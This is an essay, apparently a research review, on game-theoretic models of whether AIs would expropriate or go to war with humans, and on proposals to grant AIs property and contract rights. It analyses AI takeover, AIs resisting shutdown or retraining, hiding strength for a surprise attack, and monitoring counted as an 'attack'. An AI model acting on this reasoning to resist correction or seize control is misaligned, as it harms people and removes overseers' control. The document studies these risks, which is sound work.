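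A simple calculation shows how much fear the argument needs. Suppose that humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and that AIs take it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Every AI's wealth grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − *h*). Let *q* be the chance that an AI later loses everything because the taking weakened property rights. If the taking destroys nothing and property is otherwise safe, it pays on average when:

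(1 − *q*) / (1 − *h*) > 1, or more simply *q* < *h*

Alaska holds less than one per cent of American wealth, and dividing it among the other Americans would give each about $3,000. Even a one per cent chance of losing everything would make seizing that wealth a bad bargain. But if humans owned 90 per cent of everything, as they might early in an AI economy, AIs would be deterred from taking it only if they thought the attempt at least 90 per cent likely to ruin them. At that stage people would have to rely on being useful or able to resist.

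The human share would probably not stay that high. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a dual economy in which people and AIs both accumulate capital. Even if AIs respect human property, the AI economy grows so much faster that the human share gradually vanishes. AIs would then gain relatively little by seizing human property, which supports Assadi's argument, provided that the fear of being expropriated next does not shrink too. Growiec and his co-authors also warn that two economies on a finite planet may conflict over energy, land and minerals, and that sufficiently capable AIs might then disregard human property.

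Companies would also need a reason to build AIs they could not own. Assadi suggests that they would train AIs that choose to hand over their wages, which would give each company a commercial incentive to solve alignment. A company would bear the whole loss if its AI kept its wages, but only part of the harm from an AI revolt, which would endanger everyone. Filan replied that a company that could train an AI to give up its wages could presumably train it to do anything else, which would make property rights much less important. Assadi agreed that they would have little point if alignment were guaranteed forever. He expects early AIs to be easy to align but later ones to drift from their makers' values, and he thinks people will need property rights then. If alignment proves hard from the start, the proposal would in effect pause development, because developers could not recover their costs.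 Assadi would also consider a compromise in which the developer keeps part of the AI's earnings.

### The fear of being next

Filan doubted that AIs would see themselves in humans' place. Alaskans do useful work and have a lot in common with other Americans. In the world Assadi imagines, humans do no useful work, so AIs could cut them off and leave every producer alone.

Assadi answered by imagining weak AI models (A), middling ones (B) and strong ones (C). The A models are still useful when humans are not, but as AI improves, they too will become useless while still owning their savings. An A model that helps set a precedent for taking property from the useless therefore puts its own savings at risk. Human workers have a similar reason to protect pensions, because they expect to draw one.

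This reasoning applies only to AIs that expect to become obsolete, and Filan pointed out that the best possible AI would not. He imagined an economy in which such AIs do 60 per cent of the work and weaker ones do the rest. Assadi thought that the weaker AIs, after seeing humans lose everything, might strike or demand higher wages, and that the stronger ones could then lose more than they had gained. Filan replied that the stronger AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves, which Americans who conquered Alaska could not do. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first. He also expected any economy to go on needing small, cheap models for simple work. Both men regarded the physical security of computers as an open question. In this scenario, human safety depends on the weaker AIs' resistance, which the stronger ones might prevent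 by offering them a share of the humans' property.

A rule that depends on expectations can also break down. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of taking some human property, and that the first taking would weaken everyone else's reason to hold back. If those chances were independent, 139 AIs would be enough to make at least one taking more likely than not. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

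Assadi considers three arrangements that might replace general property rights, including one in which a single superintelligence owns everything. He concedes that an AI able to do everything alone would have no practical reason to hold back. Such an AI might arise from a runaway improvement in software. In the model he uses, this happens if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that recent progress met that condition. But he expects progress to be harder when the supply of chips is fixed, and puts the chance of a runaway at 5 to 10 per cent.

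Alternatively, AIs with superhuman powers of coordination might respect only one another's property. Assadi replies that even rational parties can fail to agree when they cannot verify each other's strength or bind their future selves, and that AIs will reduce these problems but not eliminate them. The remaining possibility is that all AIs respect only the property of AIs. He considers this unlikely because the world can divide along many other lines, including between mixed groups of people and AIs. He argues that denying AIs rights would make the line between AIs and humans the obvious one. He compares this to slave revolts and their aftermath, such as Jean-Jacques Dessalines's order to kill the French in Haiti in 1804.

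His doubts about coordination count mainly against the idea that AIs will act as a single agent. Taking property only from humans would require much less coordination. AIs would have to agree on who is human, which is usually easy to check, and each would have to expect the others to take only from humans.

Filan thought people's treatment of animals was a warning, because humans kill pigs without worrying that this will encourage AIs to kill humans. Assadi answered that animals do not respect a rule against killing either, and that most people have never considered that something more capable might succeed them. AIs, by contrast, will know that better models are coming. People who work on AI risk do expect to be succeeded, so they provide a partial test of this argument. Filan's impression was that vegetarianism is more common among them than in the general population but that most still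 eat meat.

### Enforcement, votes and taxes

Assadi compares people living among advanced AIs to a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may never understand Amazon's contracts or software, but Amazon does not take his stall. Assadi concludes that the weaker party needs to understand only the basic rules, provided both sides began in the same property system. But Amazon has no army, and it faces police and courts it does not control. In an economy where AIs do all the work, the police and judges would presumably be AIs or depend on them. AIs that police one another will protect people only if they regard theft from a human as a threat to themselves, and Filan doubted that they would.

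*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that considers corporations run by AIs, responds to the worry about disempowerment by saying that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Human voters could then insist that the state enforce their claims. The Intelligence Curse gives a reason to doubt that the state would keep serving them. When governments and companies get their revenue from AI instead of from workers, they lose their incentive to invest in people, much as governments that depend on oil revenue do. Voters might keep their formal rights but lose much of the bargaining power that makes officials respect those rights.

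People could also lose access to land and energy without any theft, as Noah Smith warned. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes an extreme version, in which solar panels and other infrastructure for machines become more profitable than farms, and most of the remaining people starve within a few years.

Land would protect its owners from this better than money would. Suppose an AI company would pay $100,000 a year to rent a plot large enough to feed one family and put solar panels on it. A year's food from a similar plot must then cost at least $100,000, because the farmer could rent out the land instead. A family that owns its plot can go on growing food there, but a family with $20,000 a year from savings cannot buy enough to eat, even though nobody has taken anything from it. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) point out that governments can tax something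 in fixed supply, such as land, without reducing the amount available, and use the money to compensate those who lose.

AIs that controlled a legislature could use the same tax to dispossess people. If the tax were 20 per cent of the market rent, the family growing its own food would owe $20,000 a year and would have to rent out a fifth of its plot to pay. At 100 per cent, it would have to rent out the whole plot and hand over all the rent. The tax could apply equally to people and AIs, so even the kind of common law Hanson wanted might not protect people. AIs that owned land would have reason to object, but those that rented it or received the revenue could gain. Assadi proposes economic rights for AIs and does not rely on giving them votes. But he expects AIs to own most property eventually whatever people do, and rich owners often influence laws without a majority of votes.

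### Owners who stayed secure while others lost everything

To explain why AIs would hesitate to attack humans, Assadi adapts Martin Niemöller's lines about keeping silent while the authorities come for other people. Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor, supported Hitler at first but turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi concludes from this that people protect themselves by respecting the rights of others. The example of German business under the same regime supports his argument much less.

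Germany had 100,000 Jewish firms in 1933, according to Yad Vashem's *German Entrepreneurs and Jewish Policy in the Third Reich*. By 1938 the regime had cut the number of Jewish retailers from 50,000 to 9,000 through "Aryanisation", the removal of Jewish owners from the economy. It also took private possessions by largely legal means. Special taxes, blocked accounts and confiscatory decrees progressively robbed Jews of everything they had, according to a collection of papers from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum.

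Other owners kept much of the control over their businesses. In *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, Buchheim and Scherner (2006) argue that industrial firms still had plenty of room to make their own production and investment plans, despite rationing and licensing. They add that even for war-related projects, the state generally respected freedom of contract and offered firms a choice of terms. The historian Peter Hayes calls parts of their account simplistic and misleading, so the extent of this freedom is disputed. But even a firm under heavy state direction was treated very differently from a Jewish shopkeeper.

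Assadi attributes the Holocaust to irrational ideology, which is not the usual concern about AI. Such ideology may explain why the regime attacked Jews, but his argument also predicts that other owners would become afraid. Buchheim and Scherner instead describe firms that continued to plan and invest. Most of these owners could tell that they were not in the targeted group. The regime defined its victims largely by ancestry, and a non-Jewish owner could not later acquire Jewish ancestry, whereas workers grow old and models become obsolete.

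The dissolution of the English monasteries, which Henry VIII's government began in the 1530s, suggests that seizing only some owners' property can even increase production. In *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2021) compared parishes that the Dissolution affected with others. Nobody could sell monastic land before the Dissolution, which created a market for it. The affected parishes later had more agricultural innovation, higher yields and more people working outside farming, and ultimately became more industrial. This does not prove that other landowners felt secure, because comparing parishes would not reveal a loss of confidence that affected the whole country equally. But people still bought and improved land that the Crown had just seized. AIs might similarly expect to make better use of human land than its owners do.

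Assadi considers colonial Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything served the takers' interests. European settlers killed many of the Aboriginal inhabitants and removed most of the survivors to a penal settlement, where they gradually died out, although some Aboriginal Tasmanians had descendants elsewhere. Assadi emphasises that the technological gap was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. If AIs develop gradually within human law, he expects their relations with people to be more like those between Amazon and the ice cream seller. But German Jews and English monks shared a legal system with their neighbours, and it did not protect their property. In Assadi's own account of the taking of Native American land, it was other Native nations that learned to distrust the United States.

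Owners are therefore likely to be most afraid of being next when they cannot tell where expropriation will stop. If AIs took humans' property because humans were useless, every AI that expected to become obsolete would have reason to worry. If they took it because the owners were human, an AI would only have to worry that the definition of the targeted group might expand, as Niemöller found when the regime reached his congregation. People could make it harder to target humans alone by owning companies jointly with AIs and lending AIs money, so that freezing human accounts would also hurt AI partners and borrowers. Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose their property in them. He puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent with AI property rights, and perhaps twice that without them.

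## The cost of conflict: Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

Assadi expects AIs to spare human property because each fears that its own would be taken next. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, start instead from the losses that fighting causes. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026) argues that AIs with a few basic legal rights would gain more by trading with people than by attacking them.

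### Why a bargain should beat a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars happen. War is costly, so rational leaders should always be able to find a division that both sides prefer to fighting.

Suppose that an AI and humanity are dividing everything of value, which counts as 1. The AI would win a war with probability 0.7, the winner would take everything, and the war would cost each side 0.1. By fighting, the AI can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and humanity can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The AI will therefore accept any share of at least 0.6, and humanity will let it have up to 0.8. More generally, if the AI wins with probability *p*, and war costs the AI *c* and humanity *d*, both sides prefer peace when the AI's share *x* satisfies:

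*p* − *c* ≤ *x* ≤ *p* + *d*

Such a range exists however strong the AI is, but its position depends on who would win. If the AI has a 0.99 chance of winning and would lose only 0.01 of what is at stake by fighting, it can expect 0.98 from a war, so humans can get at most 0.02 from a settlement. Heavier human losses in a war would not raise that maximum, because they would only make people willing to accept less. Peace may therefore leave people much worse off than they are today, a possibility Mohseni explores with a bargaining model.

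Fearon gave two main reasons why rational sides might still fight. Each side may have information about its own strength that it cannot prove to the other, and a side that is growing stronger may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep to today's terms. He gave less weight to disputes over things that the sides cannot divide. Salib's example is global hegemony, since there can be only one hegemon.

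### Hidden strength

Suppose that the AI's chance of winning is either 0.8 or 0.4, and only the AI knows which. War again costs each side 0.1. A strong AI will refuse any share below 0.7, while a weak one will accept 0.3. If humans offer 0.7, they are sure of peace and keep 0.3. If they offer 0.3, they keep 0.7 when the AI is weak, but when it is strong they have to fight, and can expect only 0.1. Let *w* be the probability that the AI is weak. The low offer is better for humans on average if:

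0.7*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) > 0.3, or more simply *w* > 1/3

Humans could therefore rationally accept an almost two-in-three risk of war. The AI cannot prevent this by saying that it is strong, because a weak AI would gain by saying the same.

In *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, another episode of AXRP, Filan asked whether small contests between people and AIs, perhaps games, could reveal who would win a real war. Salib replied that uncertainty alone does not cause wars. If both sides give the AI a 60 per cent chance of winning, they have no reason to fight, because they agree on what fighting is worth. War becomes a danger when their estimates differ and neither side can prove its own, as when someone says they have studied kung fu but may be bluffing.

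Filan suggested that good tests of AI capabilities might provide the same information with less tension, and Salib agreed. Such tests would work less well on an AI planning a surprise attack, since it would have reason to appear weak. Salib and Goldstein also oppose broad privacy rights for AIs, because these would make the AIs' strength harder to judge.

### Rising power

A bargain can also fail when both sides know each side's chance of winning a war. Suppose that humanity and an AI share an output of 1 in each of ten periods. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.5 in the first period and 0.95 from then on. The winner keeps all later output, and war costs each side 0.1 of every period's output. If humans fight at once, they can expect 0.4 in each period, or 4 in total.

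If humans wait, they can get at most the whole output, 1, in the first period. After that, the AI can expect 0.85 per period from fighting, so it will leave humans at most 0.15 in each of the other nine periods. Their total is then at most 1 + 9 × 0.15 = 2.35, which is less than they can expect from attacking immediately.

The AI would like to prevent this attack, which leaves it with only 4 as well. It could promise people 0.45 of the output in every period, which would give them 4.5 and leave it with 5.5. But once the AI had become strong, keeping the promise would give it 4.95 over the last nine periods, while breaking the promise by force would give it 7.65. People can foresee this, so they have no reason to believe the promise. This is a commitment problem, and it would arise even if the AI were sincere in the first period.

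The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the AI's chance of winning instead rose by 0.05 each period, reaching 0.95 in the tenth, it could avoid a fight in every period by making concessions early. Humans could get as much as 5.95 in total without fighting, although their share of the last period's output would still be at most 0.15.

Filan raised a similar worry with Salib. People might send an AI computer chips in return for a medical treatment, and the AI might use the chips to become better at war before it delivered anything. If people expected AIs to become overwhelmingly strong, they might strike first, and AIs that expected this might strike even earlier. Salib thought this was moderately worrying. He accepted that if both sides could foresee a war at a known date, they would reason backwards and start it now.

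He also pointed out that countries mostly behave as if peaceful dealings could continue indefinitely. The United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources, but buying coffee is cheaper than fighting. The gap in power in that example is large but fairly stable. Nobody expects Americans to have no use for Guatemalan workers in a few years, but many people expect this of AIs and human workers.

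### Present law as a prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein think that present law would push people and misaligned AIs towards war from the start. The law treats an AI as its developer's property. If the AI's goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the developer will want to shut the AI down or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist, and the authorities would side with the developer. A shutdown benefits the developer but exposes everybody to the risk of retaliation.

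In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. Human attacks include shutting AIs down, retraining them and taking total control of them. An AI attack is anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. Both sides aim for a permanent result, because a temporary one would invite a counterattack.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
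| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. Both end up with 1,000, although both would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only equilibrium.

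The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order reflects the assumptions that a successful attack benefits the attacker, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that mutual attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Threatening legal penalties would not help, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose.

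Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, also models a choice without bargaining or trade. An AI earns a reward *r* in each period. Its discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the next period relative to the present one. While it remains under human control, people shut it down with probability *s* in each period. It can instead seize control, which always succeeds but costs it *C* and the first period's reward. The two choices are worth:

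staying under human control = *r* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *s*))

seizing control = *γr* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, staying is worth about 50 periods' reward to the AI, and seizing control is worth 99 minus the losses from doing so. The AI therefore gains by seizing control unless those losses exceed about 49 periods' reward. Saklakov proves that if the AI would be no worse off overall by seizing control, no stable peace exists, because people will foresee the attack and try to act first.

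The result depends heavily on the chance of shutdown. If that chance is zero, staying is worth 100 periods' reward, and seizing control is worth at most 99. An AI that was certain people would never shut it down would have no reason to fight, even in this model.

### Protection from shutdown

Salib and Goldstein consider, as one possible remedy, a law that would stop developers from deleting a misaligned AI but still let them make it work for them. In their example, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI does better than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. This equilibrium is peaceful but odd, because people would be in more danger if they were kinder and left the AI alone. It could then get 5,000 by attacking, compared with 3,000 by keeping the peace.

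The arrangement is also fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI must receive more than 1,000 to obey, and humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it. Together these require more than 4,000, so 3,999 cannot satisfy both. And because everything the AI gains comes at humans' expense, humans would be tempted to repeal the law, particularly if they saw the AI growing stronger. An AI that expected repeal would have the same reason to attack as before.

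### Many small trades

People and AIs could not solve the problem by signing a contract not to attack each other. If one side broke the contract and won, no court would remain to enforce it. But a court could enforce an ordinary trade, such as computing time for a new vaccine.

Without enforcement, a sale is itself a small prisoner's dilemma. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an honest exchange gives each side 3. A buyer who takes the goods without paying, or a seller who keeps both the money and the goods, gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Neither trusts the other, so they do not trade and each has 1. If the cheated side can sue, the court makes the other side pay, and after legal costs both have 2, so cheating brings less than the 3 from an honest exchange.

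For this to work, AIs would need the right to make contracts. They would also need property rights, so that people couldn't simply take their earnings, and the right to sue under tort law over injuries such as theft or damage. Without that protection, people could threaten to destroy them unless they agreed to bad terms. Corporations already have these rights. Salib and Goldstein think AIs probably don't need political rights, and that rights to reproduce or improve themselves would make AIs more dangerous.

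A single trade brings each side only 3, but the two sides can trade again, while a successful attack ends the relationship. After 1,667 trades, each has 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. The choice then becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0; humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

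Peace is now an equilibrium, because an AI that expects people to keep trading does best to trade too, and so do people who expect the AI to keep trading.

The calculation gives future trades the same value as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general just mean more trades were necessary, but if the discounting is steep enough, no number is enough. If each side values the next trade at *δ* times the present one, an endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − *δ*), which is more than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the series is worth only 3,000. The condition is easier to meet when trade is frequent. An AI that makes 1,000 trades a year meets it by valuing next year about 55 per cent as much as this year. Patience makes peace more attractive in this model, whereas in Saklakov's it makes takeover more attractive.

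In the model, an attacker also loses what it gained from earlier trades. An AI that has made 5,001 by trading and then attacks ends up with 5,000, not 10,001. If it could keep its earlier gains, it would have reason not to attack only while it expected at least another 5,000 from future trade.

This assumption determines the result of the three-round game in the article's appendix. Each round of trade gives each side 4, a surprise attack gives the attacker 10, and a mutual attack gives each side 2. Three rounds of trade give each side 12, more than a surprise attack would, so both trade throughout. But if attackers kept their earlier gains, a side that had made 8 by trading could attack in the last round and finish with 18. Both would plan to do so, which would give each a reason to attack in the second round, and then in the first. They would fight at once and get 2 each. Salib and Goldstein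 do say that peace requires a game with no fixed last round.

Even in an endless game, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack than to trade. If the whole series of trades is worth 5,001, trading is the better choice only for a side that is at least 99.9 per cent sure the other is peaceful. If it is worth 10,000, a little more than a one-in-six chance that the other is peaceful is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting rights early, while people can still dominate AIs completely. Giving up that advantage would be a sacrifice, which would make people's peaceful intentions more believable.

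As evidence that trade encourages peace, Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities, where a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but the people studied could not replace their trading partners with copies of themselves.

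### AIs that need nothing from people

Salib and Goldstein make an exception for AIs so powerful that they need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. Such an AI could win with trivial losses, before people could even destroy the resources it wanted. Giving it rights would not change its behaviour, and in this case, they write, "We are dead either way." They think only a nearly omnipotent AI would fit this description, since even a very capable one would probably face some risk in a war and have some use for human work.

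But an AI could prefer war long before that. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI attacks whenever victory is worth more than future trade, so a small risk and a slight need for people may not restrain it. In the example with hamburgers and videos, a day's trade was worth only a thousandth of the energy the AI could seize.

The proposal could also make the eventual war worse. An AI of moderate power might trade peacefully, use its earnings to become much stronger, and attack when people could no longer resist. Salib and Goldstein argue that gains from trade avoid the trap of rising power, because both sides benefit from waiting. This holds only if the gains are large enough. In the ten-period example, suppose that peaceful trade adds *g* to output in every period and that humans receive all of it. They could then get up to 2.35 + 10*g* by waiting, compared with an expected 4 from fighting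 at once. Trade would have to raise output by 16.5 per cent to make the two equal, or by 33 per cent if the AI kept half the gains.

Salib and Goldstein would make AI rights conditional on duties. The law could forbid AIs from investing in weapons or political influence and from improving themselves without human oversight. It could also require them to report what they were doing. AIs with money and contracts would have something to lose, so fines could deter them.

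People could also raise the cost of war for AIs, for example with an off switch that worked some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. In the earlier example, humans facing an AI with a 0.99 chance of winning could get at most 0.02. If such a system raised the AI's cost of war from 0.01 to 0.21, they could get up to 0.22. The AI would have to believe that people would use the system, and that it could not disable the system first.

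Filan asked how much the proposal depends on people keeping a comparative advantage. Salib said it was very important that the end of useful trade not be obvious in advance. Filan joked that people should therefore not look into it, or at least not tell the AIs the results. Salib concluded that more knowledge would probably help, because people could use the law to steer towards a future in which trade continued. He also accepted that very low wages or the effort of dealing with people could undo the benefits of trade.

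### Making the rights work

Filan also pointed out that people rarely sue over small purchases and rely more on a seller's reputation, which might work for AIs without any new law. Salib agreed that reputation matters, but thought it works best in small communities where people deal with each other repeatedly. Larger transactions between strangers generally need courts. A good reputation would also be of little use to an AI whose owner could legally empty its account.

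A harder problem is work that people cannot check. An AI might sell a vaccine that seems safe but kills its users five years later. Salib replied that a contract can work even if the seller does not care about the buyer, as long as the seller prefers payment to a lawsuit. He added that the time limit for suing often starts when someone discovers the harm or reasonably could have. This would help with ordinary defects, but if the vaccine killed enough people to let AIs take over, no court would be left to hear the claim, and a contract not to go to war has the same problem.

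The law would also have to decide what counts as one AI. It might be a set of weights (the numbers a system learns in training), the weights plus the software around them, or a single conversation. Salib would choose the definition that made contracts easiest to enforce and that grouped systems with similar aims. He noted that families once held property as a single unit, usually under the father's control. The choice also affects the model, which treats all AIs as one player, because a fine on one copy might not deter a thousand others with the same goal.

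As with Assadi's proposal, companies would need a reason to build AIs they could not own. Salib suggested that an AI might owe its developer 15 or 20 per cent of its revenue until investors had made a hundred times their money. Filan observed that this would discourage some trade between people and AIs, though less if the payments eventually ended.

Some existing safety measures would also have to change. In Salib and Goldstein's game, monitoring a misaligned AI so closely that it can do only what its developers want counts as an attack. Salib thought developers could instead use similar monitoring to detect crimes. He also warned that testing an AI before release could provoke conflict if failing meant shutdown or retraining. This is awkward for the proposal, because tests are also one of the best ways to prevent either side from misjudging the other's strength.

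### Goldstein on the likelihood of war

Goldstein's separate paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model of war to AIs with roughly human capabilities. He expects bargaining to fail unusually often. He thinks the two sides are likely to disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people don't understand the inner workings of AI systems well, and humans and AIs may draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

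He also expects severe commitment problems. AI capabilities may increase rapidly and in sudden jumps, like the one in the ten-period example. People and AIs may also lack focal points that help limit a conflict, such as a river that two armies both treat as the border. They have no history of such conventions, so one side might mistake the other's routine action for the start of an attack.

Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, designing AIs to be more like humans, and letting them take part in democratic institutions. The last goes further than his article with Salib, which makes no firm recommendation on political rights. Better measurement would reduce the risk of war through misjudgment but could increase the risk of pre-emptive war. If people learned from a test that an AI's chance of winning was about to jump from 0.5 to 0.95, they would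 have a reason to attack immediately. A cap on capabilities could remove that reason if both sides could verify that it was working.

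## Trade or force: the United States and Native American nations

For about a century after independence, the United States both bought land from Native American nations and took it by force. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) examined the incentives behind this history and asked why warfare became more common if both sides preferred a settlement to violence.

Both sides of the debate about AI have cited this history. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) lists the study among evidence that cooperation can survive without a government to enforce it. Yudkowsky has used the same history to argue that comparative advantage never guaranteed that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

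### When buying is cheaper than fighting

In Anderson and McChesney's model, settlers and Native people with rival claims to land choose between negotiating and fighting by comparing the losses and effort each would involve. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* gives two examples of what affects this choice. Better weapons reduce a side's losses in fighting, so disputes are more likely to turn violent. Clear land rights that neighbouring nations recognise make negotiation easier, because a buyer knows whom to pay. The price of land depends on how each side expects to fare in a war, as in Fearon's bargaining range.

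Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 both to settlers and to the nation living on it. The settlers would win a war with probability 0.7, and fighting would cost each side 20. The settlers can expect 70 − 20 = 50 from fighting, so they will pay up to 50 for the land. The nation can expect 30 − 20 = 10, so it will accept any price above 10. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| | Most the settlers would pay | Least the nation would accept | Room for a deal |
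|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Settlers' chance of winning is 0.9 | 30 | −10 | 40 |
| Land is worth only 40 to the nation | 50 | −8 | 58 |
| Land is worth 250 to the nation | 50 | 55 | None |
| Nation believes the settlers' chance is only 0.3 | 50 | 50 | None |
| Taxpayers bear 15 of the settlers' 20 | 35 | 10 | 25 |

A negative number means that the nation would rather leave without payment than fight. Greater strength on the settlers' side therefore lowers the price, possibly to nothing, without making war more attractive than a purchase. War becomes likely when the two sides disagree about who would win, when the nation values the land far more than the settlers do, or when someone else pays for the fighting.

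Negotiation also has costs, such as the cost of finding out who can speak for a nation and whether its members will keep to the agreement. If these costs come to 30, the starting case still ends in a purchase, but the settlers whose war is funded mostly by taxpayers will fight.

### Treaties, battles and the army

Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, according to a newspaper column summarising Anderson and McChesney's data, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. The number of battles soared after the Civil War. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* reports that Congress voted in 1871 to ratify no more treaties with Native nations. It also gives Anderson and McChesney's figure of some $800 million paid for Native land by the twentieth century.

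Part of their explanation is geographical. Many eastern nations farmed, and their neighbours recognised their boundaries. The nations of the Great Plains moved with the bison, which made it harder for them to enforce a claim to a particular area and for the government to negotiate over it.

The other part is the standing army that the United States established during the Mexican War of 1846–48. Settlers had previously fought for land themselves or relied on local militias, so they had good reason to seek peace. A permanent army spread the expense over all taxpayers and shifted the danger to professional soldiers. It also created officers whose careers and budgets benefited from war. According to FEE's *Why the Founding Fathers Feared a Standing Army* (2019), Anderson and McChesney estimated that the new army added almost 12 battles a year, and its expansion before and during the Civil War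 about 25, after allowing for factors such as population and newly settled land.

These estimates are hard to interpret, because the Mexican War also brought the United States an enormous western territory where other Native nations lived. In later work with P. J. Hill, Anderson gave white population growth and political pressure to move west as further causes, according to an Independent Institute review. Wars also created support for armies. Windisch (2018) describes how, in the 1790s, half a century before the Mexican War, a crushing defeat by a confederation of Native nations persuaded many Americans that they needed a standing army. The army also shrank for about a decade after 1867, while the wars on the Plains continued.

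Settlers did not always hold back when they bore the risk themselves. In a letter described by the Papers of the War Department, Henry Knox, the first Secretary of War, complained to President Washington that too many white people on the frontier wanted to seize land by force. The army probably made war more likely by shifting its burden to others, but many other changes at the same time may also have affected the figures of 12 and 25 battles.

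### Purchases under threat

A more basic dispute concerns the treaties. Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, accepts that the United States won little land directly in battle, but calls "raid or trade" a false dichotomy. In his view, American officials combined purchase, trickery and threats in whatever way got the land at the lowest cost. He thinks they would have been more brutal, or more humane, if that had cost less.

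In 1786, American negotiators told the Shawnee that the lives of their women and children depended on accepting the terms. Knox later admitted that the country was in no condition to fight such a war. In 1820, Andrew Jackson threatened to destroy the Choctaw nation if it did not give up land. After an 1823 treaty with the Seminoles, one of the Americans involved wrote that the Seminoles had agreed only because they believed the United States could and would force them.

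The United States also acquired land by exploiting divisions among and within nations. William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory and later president, would buy disputed land from one claimant, leaving the others to sign or risk getting nothing. By 1803 the Kaskaskia had powerful enemies and only about 30 members, and they ceded southern Illinois partly in return for protection. American negotiators routinely bribed chiefs. In the 1820s, when the Creek nation's recognised leaders refused to sell their land in Georgia, negotiators bribed a faction to sign a treaty selling it. The Creeks executed the faction's leader for treason, but the treaty gave the United States leverage, and the recognised leaders soon agreed to sell.

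Kades uses a small game to explain why threats were worthwhile even when war was not. Each side can be tough or conciliatory. If both are tough, they fight, and the United States gets 2 and the Native nation 0. If both are conciliatory, each gets 5. If only the United States is tough, it gets 9 and the Native nation 1. If only the Native nation is tough, it gets 7 and the United States 3. In both equilibria, exactly one side is tough. If the United States can convince the Native nation that it will not give way, it gets 9 without fighting, so it has a strong reason to build forts, bluff and display its weapons.

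Opinions differ on whether the purchases were coerced. Felix Cohen, who founded American Indian law as a field of study, argued that the price had satisfied the sellers except in a few cases of military duress. But in 1955 the Supreme Court described the treaties as the will of conquerors, not as sales. Even Wood (1992), whose thesis committee Anderson chaired, concluded in *The elasticity of force* that the government had used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid.

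A count of treaties and battles cannot settle this question, because treaties signed under threat count as trade and the count omits violence outside battles. Treaties outnumbered battles in the 1830s, even though the government forced most of the Cherokee nation out of its homeland late in that decade and thousands of people died.

*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) presents a model in which settlers first choose how much violence to use, including threats and the disruption of food supplies. The nation then decides how strongly to resist, the settlers offer a price, and the nation accepts it or goes to war. In the model, settlers use violence to reduce the price, and they use more of it when violence is less of a burden on them or resistance is more of a burden on the nation. Because the nation may accept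 a price that violence has reduced, a peaceful exchange does not prove that it consented.

Their model also includes the nation's economic dependence on settlers. The more dependent the nation is, the more it values what settlers pay. If the nation in the table's starting case values settlers' money at half its face value, it will want at least 20 for its land instead of 10. Dependence makes a sale easier to arrange and war less likely by lowering the price the nation will accept.

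### Disease and the loss of game

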